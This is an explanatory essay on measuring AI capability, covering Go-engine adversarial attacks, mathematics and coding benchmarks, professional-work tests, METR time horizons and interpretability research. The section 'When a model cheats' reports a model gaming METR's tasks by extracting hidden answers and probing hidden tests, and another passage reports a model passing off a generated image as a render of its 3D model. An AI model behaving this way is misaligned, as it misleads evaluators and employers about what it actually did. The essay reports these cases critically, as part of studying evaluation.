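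Attempts to fix the weakness have worked only against known attacks. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo remained vulnerable even after training against the attack. In 2024 some of the same researchers tried three defences: training on ring positions that people had set up by hand, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the usual convolutional network with a transformer. Some of these stopped the old adversaries, but the researchers trained new ones that beat each defence.

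A machine's blind spots matter more in jobs where someone gains by finding them. A tax inspector faces evaders who look for such weaknesses, while a radiologist looking for tumours has no such opponent. People can be tricked too, but a Go player who lost a ring of stones to a trick would watch for it in the next game. The Go program KataGo's weights do not change between games, so it keeps losing in the same way until somebody retrains it.

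### Examinations that stopped being hard

Test writers have tried to keep ahead of the machines with harder questions. FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has about fifty research-level problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a run in which GPT-5 Pro scored 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

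These figures are not strictly comparable, because Astra's score comes from a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) introduced that set as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model rarely gets credit on a problem whose official answer is wrong, so the earlier scores may understate what the earlier models could do.

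OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, which raises the suspicion of contamination, meaning that a model saw test questions in training. Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of those OpenAI had. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference could easily be chance.

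The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 to test expert knowledge as a whole. It has about 2,500 questions from specialists in over a hundred subjects, and the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Early models scored below 10%, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 38% without tools. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had official answers that conflicted with published research.

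The way the organisers chose questions makes such errors likely. Suppose that specialists submit 100 questions, 5 of them with a wrong official answer, and that the models give the official answer to 80% of the 95 sound questions and to none of the bad ones. Discarding every question where the models gave the official answer leaves 19 sound questions and the 5 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to 21%. Someone who answered all the remaining questions correctly would score below 100%.

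The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, avoids this problem because its organisers set and mark it for people. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had earned unofficial gold medals by solving five of the six problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. In a parallel test, models already on the market had failed to produce one completely correct solution. The olympiad's president said that he could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used. Models often write many solutions and submit the one they rate best. If a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts and can tell which attempt is right, ten attempts will give it a solution with probability

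1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.99.

A student would need the help of nine other people to make ten attempts this way. An employer would not consider this cheating, since she pays for the result, but she would have to pay for all ten attempts.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own olympiad gold medal, he was in no position to help the researchers there. The models took about a year to get from olympiad gold to helping researchers, a step that takes people years.

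### Faulty marking and partial credit

A model's score on a software benchmark can be too high for one reason and too low for another. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real bugs from open-source projects to fix, and automatic tests check its fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

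Bad tests lower a model's score and contamination raises it. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that wrote its own sound repairs might fail many of these, while one that remembered the project's published repairs would pass. A score in the high nineties could therefore partly reflect memorization, and a comparison of two models could rank the weaker one higher.

Tests of computer use raise the further problem of whether to give credit for partly completed tasks. OSWorld, from 2024, requires a model to operate ordinary programs from screenshots. When it came out, the best model completed 12% of the tasks and people completed 72%. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version. But models complete few of the tasks in full on its successor, OSWorld 2.0. One would expect this of longer tasks because errors accumulate, as in LeCun's argument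 about long answers. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a thirty-step task only 21% of the time if it never corrects itself. It might still get a respectable score with partial credit, but someone who receives an expense claim with one wrong entry has to find the error.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. The player gets no instructions and must discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, to measure how efficiently a system learns something new.

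To play a game, a model needs a harness, software that passes it the state of the game, passes back its moves, and controls what it retains between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares one model's results in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its private reasoning between moves and summarized long histories, and Astra's best score was 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

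OpenAI had already found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retained reasoning and summaries raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48%. The company was recommending its own product, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support its finding.

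A system's architecture therefore includes both the network and the software around it. In the Standard harness, Astra was like a player who has to write a note after every move and then forgets everything else. The adapter gave it something closer to a person's memory of what she was thinking. In this respect the more human-like arrangement worked better, and it didn't require redesigning the network. A forecaster who sees a model fail should find out whether the harness is at fault, because programmers can change a harness in days. She should also compare scores from the same harness. News reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

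ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines. In the adapter setup, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, even though the median counts only people who completed the level. In the Standard harness, it took notes on a game's rules in its own compact algebraic shorthand. In a third setup, where it could run code, it wrote maze solvers and other tools for particular games. Neural networks can evidently produce the explicit symbols that Gary Marcus thinks they lack, at least when they have somewhere to write them down.

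The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay ARC Prize's human testers for about 1,470 attempts at a game. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Contamination is much less of a worry with unsolved research problems, because there is no published answer to remember. In First Proof, a trial in early 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems and held back the solutions. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the models together had solved perhaps eight, but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Crucial mistakes were buried in tedious calculations, where a reader could easily miss them.

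An OpenAI model had a clearer success with a geometry problem. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than his conjecture allows, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was a general-purpose one, not one built for mathematics.

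On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. The company estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at thirty in his own field and thought seven were relevant, one of which had been formally verified. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some manuscripts were unreadable, and one senior mathematician who tried a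 paper on one of his favourite problems said in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that as a journal editor he would have binned it.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) records that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Such a check is close to conclusive about the statement in the code, but it does not show that this statement means the same as the one in the paper. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched for OpenAI's results.

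The gap had already appeared in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. One step in OpenAI's paper relies on controlling four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the code assumes control of five, so the code proves a weaker claim than the paper makes. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI has since claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of physics, but it has held back the 1,147-page proof for a committee to examine, so that claim cannot yet count as evidence.

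The firmest result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, certified it a day later. The translation problem hardly arose, because Mathlib already had its own statement of the hypothesis and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

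Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. If people had to follow a machine's reasoning before accepting its results, the hypothesis would still be open. In the *Nature* debate, Chen and colleagues reserved the top tier of evidence for revolutionary discoveries. The proof is a strong candidate, though a mathematician helped to make it.

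Days later OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, again with Lean code, of a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found that Anthropic's proof had passed three independent checking programs but that nobody had documented a full review by human experts.

### The price of a check

Most of these tests supply both a question and a way to recognise the right answer. A solicitor often has to work out what her client needs before there is a question to answer, and nobody may ever learn whether her advice was the best available. Machines may be starting to find questions too. Mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its own problems, because they doubted that anyone at the company would have. Tests on samples of paid work are closer to a solicitor's work, but people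 still write the instructions.

A reliable check also makes a low success rate tolerable. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. By the company's count, it fully solved 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. A mathematician with Lean can pick out correct proofs with little effort and ignore the rest. If the model had instead offered a plausible answer to every problem, and a specialist needed a day to judge each one, she would need about seventeen days to find each solution. In many professions, she could do the work herself in less time.

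## Tests on samples of professional work

Little professional work has an answer that a computer can check, so researchers have tested machines in other ways. They have asked professionals to compare a machine's work with a colleague's, asked whether a client would accept it, and measured how long a task a machine can finish. By 2026 the best models matched or beat experts on more than four-fifths of the tasks in one test and on fewer than one in six in another, mostly because the tests used different kinds of work. Both tests also gave the models complete instructions, which few employers do.

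### Blind comparison with experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. OpenAI picked the occupations with the highest total pay, among those done mainly on a computer, in each of the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a potential client from a price list and international standards on the web. A task takes an experienced professional seven hours on average.

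For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabeled work by the expert and the machine. Each comparison took more than an hour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the test launched, and graders thought its work at least as good as the expert's 47.6% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model about fifteen months older, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

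OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but some scores for newer models come from contests between models. In Artificial Analysis's version of the test, Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5 by more than 100 points, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. The points use chess's Elo system, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. An employer cannot tell from this lead how either model would do against a professional.

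The graders made mistakes, and two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if each grader picked the better piece about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71). A machine whose work was always worse would then still win about 18% of its comparisons. GPT-4o scored lower than that, so graders presumably make fewer mistakes when one piece is plainly bad. Random mistakes pull scores towards 50%, which raises the scores of weak models and lowers those of strong ones, so they cannot explain a score of 74%. Graders could also sometimes guess which piece came from a machine, since the model Grok occasionally named itself.

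### Work that a client would accept

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) by buying past client projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and adding a few from elsewhere. They kept 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the files the freelancer had received and the finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

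Three evaluators compare the machine's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At the launch in October 2025, the best system, Manus, scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

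Better models explain only part of the rise. The first systems had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications and a second copy of the model to criticise the work. They also cost more to run, with a budget of $150 a project for Fable 5. If all 240 attempts had used the full budget, the 38 successes would have cost about $950 each, more than the average freelancer charged. Many attempts will have cost less, but someone would also have to review all 240 to find the 38 good ones.

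Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* classifies the failures of the early systems. About 46% of the failed projects were of poor quality, often amateurish, and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped too soon. About 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way. The successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval.

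### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium one, so the difference is not due to one test using stronger models. Both tests also use much the same standard, counting work that is at least as good as the professional's.

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people about four times as long on average as the tasks in GDPval, but length alone does not seem to explain why models do worse on them. Within the index, the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate did not fall as the human time rose. Models could not do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art and code that would have taken a person hours. Brand and Burnham compare both tests with a third, APEX-Agents, whose tasks in banking,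 consulting and law take people about two hours. The best score on it in February 2026 was 30%, far below the best on GDPval. APEX-Agents was designed to be hard for models, with the relevant documents mixed in with files from unrelated projects.

The form of the work explains more of the difference in results. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and usually produce a text, a spreadsheet or slides. The Remote Labor Index selects projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so many of them involve animation, product design or architecture. Language models are weaker at these. Limited software also hurt some systems' performance. The testers gave them a Linux desktop, which does not run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so the models had to use less capable substitutes.

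Neither score therefore measures the share of professional work that machines can do. GDPval is the closer guide for jobs that consist of reading and writing, and the Remote Labor Index is closer for animators. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that models had improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. If that continues, machines should slowly become more useful for most of the work in text-based jobs before they can do any large part of it alone.

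### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, puts a model's ability in units of human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had models attempt the same tasks. METR's current set has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). A model attempts each one several times, because its answers vary, and METR fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind has the form

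p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a task takes a person, p is the model's probability of completing it, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is ½, so h is the 50% time horizon. GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o3, a model of 2025, has one of about 110 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from later that year, has one of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a METR range of 75 to 350 minutes.

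A horizon of eight hours means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a person eight hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for eight hours, since it may finish such a task in twenty minutes or fail. Nor does it mean that an employer could rely on the model for a day's work, because a 50% success rate is too low for most purposes. Suppose h is eight hours and β is 1. The model then completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 90% of those that take a person 53 minutes. An employer who needed 99% could give it only tasks of about five minutes or less. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so raising it from 50% to 80% requires much shorter tasks.

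*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility of a simpler pattern, in which the model has the same chance of failing in each further hour that a task would take a human. Success would then halve with every eight hours, and the 80% horizon would be about 2.6 hours. A forecaster's choice of curve matters most for long tasks, where there are the fewest results to test it. At 24 hours, the first curve gives a success rate of 25% and the second gives 12.5%.

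This is also why METR does not trust values above 16 hours. The tasks run from a few minutes to about a day of human work. Once a model solves most of the longest ones, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the range tested and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. With β at 1, a model that solves 14 out of 20 eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 19 hours, while one that solves 16 has a horizon of 32 hours. The trend lines in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) leave out models above 16 hours for this reason.

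How long a task takes a person is a good guide to its difficulty for AI on METR's tasks, but these are nearly all software tasks, and a computer can grade them. It was a poor guide on the varied projects of the Remote Labor Index, where success rates were flat across project lengths. A software engineer could therefore learn something about her job from METR's time horizons, but an architect could learn very little.

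### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On others it put code into its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. That is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

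Counting the cheating attempts as successes raises the horizon to more than 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because some of the most informative long tasks then have no results. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

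The lowest figure is the most useful to an employer, because a programmer who passed the tests by reading them would not have done the job. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks METR marked as failures if it had been unable to cheat. The wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so part of the uncertainty is about how to supervise the model rather than about its skill.

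### Research with no marking scheme

All these tests specify what the machine must produce, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave it only a question. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, so that no model could have seen the answers, and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. The model had about six days, $3,000 for its running costs, extra computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then assessed the results as they would a conference submission.

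The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven colleagues who had predicted how the engineering would go, nine had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't get past. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author called it "a huge leap" for an agent to try a few signals without success and conclude that none could exist.

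Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same faults. The result describes models from the middle of 2026 and may not hold for the stronger ones released since. The faults still show what expert skill consists of once the engineering is no longer the obstacle.

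### Working out what to do

GDPval's tasks come with all the information a model needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. The benchmark also excludes work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a firm's own software or talking to other people. A high score is therefore evidence that machines can match experts at carrying out a task someone else has defined.

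OpenAI's researchers give agents tasks that no test writer has prepared. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. The figure doesn't show whether the researcher rescued the agent, answered a question or changed her mind, and managers interrupt junior colleagues for the same reasons. Still, in most of these tasks the researcher did not simply hand over the work and collect the result. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities.

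Machines have some ability to plan. Both authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents were much worse at deciding what would count as an answer, which the instructions could not specify.

### Steps that depend on one another

Long work is harder when an early decision shapes everything after it. One of two agents planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours of exploration. After a quick test of one method gave some positive results, it dropped the others and ended its exploration in five hours. The second agent gave up its original ideas after small experiments and settled on a negative finding. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their running-cost budget unspent.

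The same agents recovered easily from engineering faults. When four rented machines kept crashing because a directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. A crash makes it obvious that something is wrong, but discarding a promising idea after a weak experiment produces no error message, and every later step can succeed while the paper as a whole fails. Similarly, an auditor who picks the wrong accounts to examine may do every calculation correctly. LeCun's formula treats all mistakes alike, but models have become good at correcting those that show up at once.

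### Judging one's own work

Automatic judges also tend to overrate finished work. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its pass rate for older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the evaluators' 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with their 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, not from the crude 3D model submitted with it. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice.

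Better instructions remove some of the weakness. In GDPval, a prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them raised the share of runs in which it did so from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. However, 64% of its slide presentations still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%.

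Until a machine can tell which of its results are bad, a person has to check them all. Suppose an expert spends an hour checking each result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. For a seven-hour task with an 83% success rate, she needs on average

1 + 0.17 × 7 ≈ 2.2 hours,

a saving of about 69%. For a freelance project of 28.9 hours with a success rate of 15.8%, she needs 25.3 hours and saves 12%. The employer still needs the expert in both cases, but in the first he needs far fewer of her hours for the same amount of work.

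In the research trials, the automatic reviewers were harsh and the agents made poor use of their feedback. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human authors later found most damaging, but listed them among minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training, and the weakness might shrink quickly. Kirgis and colleagues could not test whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

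## Whether models work as people do inside

A blind comparison can show that a machine's report is as good as an expert's, but not whether the machine worked as the expert did. Nobody designed language models to think like people, but training might have led them to do so anyway. Researchers can look for similarities directly because they can read and change the activation of every neuron in a model, whereas they can record only a small fraction of the cells in a living brain. A neuron here is one of the network's simple units, and its activation is the number it outputs.

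### Separate neurons for separate kinds of thinking

In human brain scans, different networks of areas respond to language, formal reasoning such as mathematics and computer code, reasoning about other people's minds, and predicting how physical objects will behave. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models develop the same division. They gave 46 tasks from these four domains to six freely available models with 24 billion to 123 billion weights.

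Each task consists of pairs of prompts that are nearly the same but have different right answers. One pair asks for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. In another, someone points a flashlight at rough charcoal, which absorbs the light, or at a steel knife blade, which reflects it. For every neuron, the researchers calculated

score = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × (effect of a small change in activation on the model's preference for the right answer).

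A neuron that responds to the plural in "keys" but doesn't affect whether the model writes "is" or "are" scores zero. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model) and compared the lists.

The overlap between two tasks is the share of neurons on either task's list of top neurons that appear on both lists. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means a task shares about 23% of its top neurons with another task in its domain, and about 6% with a task in a different domain. When a computer sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps, the groups largely matched the four domains.

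Han and colleagues then interfered with the neurons to test whether they affected performance. While a model worked on one task, they took the top neurons of another task and gave them the activations that belonged to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. They also asked one model about a rubber band that had aged in a hot car. With its language neurons disabled, the model gave correct physics in bad grammar. With its physical-reasoning neurons disabled, it gave wrong physics in good grammar.

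Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so a model that only grouped similar words might show the same pattern. The best evidence against this explanation comes from GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It represents the meanings of words but fails the reasoning tasks, and its neurons separated language from everything else without separating the three kinds of reasoning. The division between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to come with the ability to do the tasks.

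The separation is far from complete. When the researchers counted the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so only a small set of neurons is specialised and the domains mostly share the rest of the network. Disabling the social-reasoning neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on social tasks and 2.0 on others, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the tasks have never been given to people in a brain scanner, so Han and colleagues assigned them to domains according to what neuroscientists know about each brain network.

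Han and colleagues compare their result to convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals such as bats and birds independently develop wings. They suggest that any system that must handle several kinds of problem benefits from handling them in separate parts, so that learning one does not disturb another. But language models learned from text written by people whose brains are already divided this way, so they are not an independent case. Networks that learn from photographs are somewhat better evidence. Han and colleagues cite one that developed separate parts for faces and objects when researchers trained it to recognise both.

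Even a complete match would show only that models and brains divide up the work in the same way. Two accounting firms may both have tax and audit departments and still prepare tax returns by very different methods. The scores show which neurons a model uses for addition, but not how it adds.

### Brain scans and shared representations

Other researchers compare models with brains. Volunteers read sentences in a scanner, and the researchers run the same sentences through a model. They fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's activations, and test it on sentences not used in the fitting. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared 43 models in this way. The best model predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings, and models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to predict brain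 activity better.

Later work found simpler explanations for much of language models' success in predicting brain activity. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues at UCLA reanalysed the same data in 2024. Earlier researchers had put sentences from the same passage into both the fitting set and the test set. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made close together look alike, and a formula that used only closeness in time did better than the language models. After the UCLA team corrected this in the main dataset, sentence length, position in the passage and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what a trained model could predict, and context added only a little. Even perfect prediction would not show that models work as people do inside, because two systems can hold the same information and use it differently.

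In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that neural networks with different designs and training data are converging on the same representation of the world, because all the data come from the same world. They tested it on pictures with captions. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the ten other pairs whose pictures a vision model represented as most similar and the ten whose captions a language model represented as most similar, then counted how many pairs were on both lists. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two pairs in ten. The researchers left open whether this was a strong signal or meant that most of the gap remained.

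In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, but the match between nearest neighbours remained. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text therefore seem to represent the same things as alike, but not to share the same overall structure.

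Language may explain some of the likeness between models and people. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that a vocabulary stores ideas that earlier generations worked out. Few people could invent words for exact numbers, but children can learn them, and people without such words struggle to keep track of exact quantities. On this view, a system that learns to predict human language also learns the categories into which people have divided the world, but it doesn't necessarily learn to use the same methods as people.

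### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A person would recognise some of the steps. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then reached Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento.

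When Claude added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit must be 5, the answer is 95, because the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

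*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already reported something similar in four other models. For 226 − 68, one neuron became active because the result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons followed other crude rules. A rule that the answer ends in 8 would narrow the range to 158, 168 and 178, and one more rule could pick out 158. Simple rules like these matched 91% of the most important neurons. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics". The rules apply to sums the model has not seen, so this is not memorisation, but it is not a single general method either.

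*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) found that small networks trained on addition learn the schoolbook steps, including carrying, although they do much of the work in parallel. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) found the same carrying method in all 29 accurate models it examined, even though their internal wiring differed. Larger, general models seem to work only partly this way. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that they handled each digit largely separately and probably used some other mechanism for the carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that the carries could be read almost perfectly from a model's middle layers, though this does not show that the model uses them.

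The difference between estimating and carrying matters for long sums. The sum of 36 and 59 ends in 5, and numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate has to be within about five of the true answer to pick out the right one. For two nine-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be within about five, or about five parts in a billion. Carrying doesn't require an estimate. In 555,555,555 + 444,444,448, the 1 carried from the last column passes through every other column to give 1,000,000,003, and a patient child who knows the method can do it.

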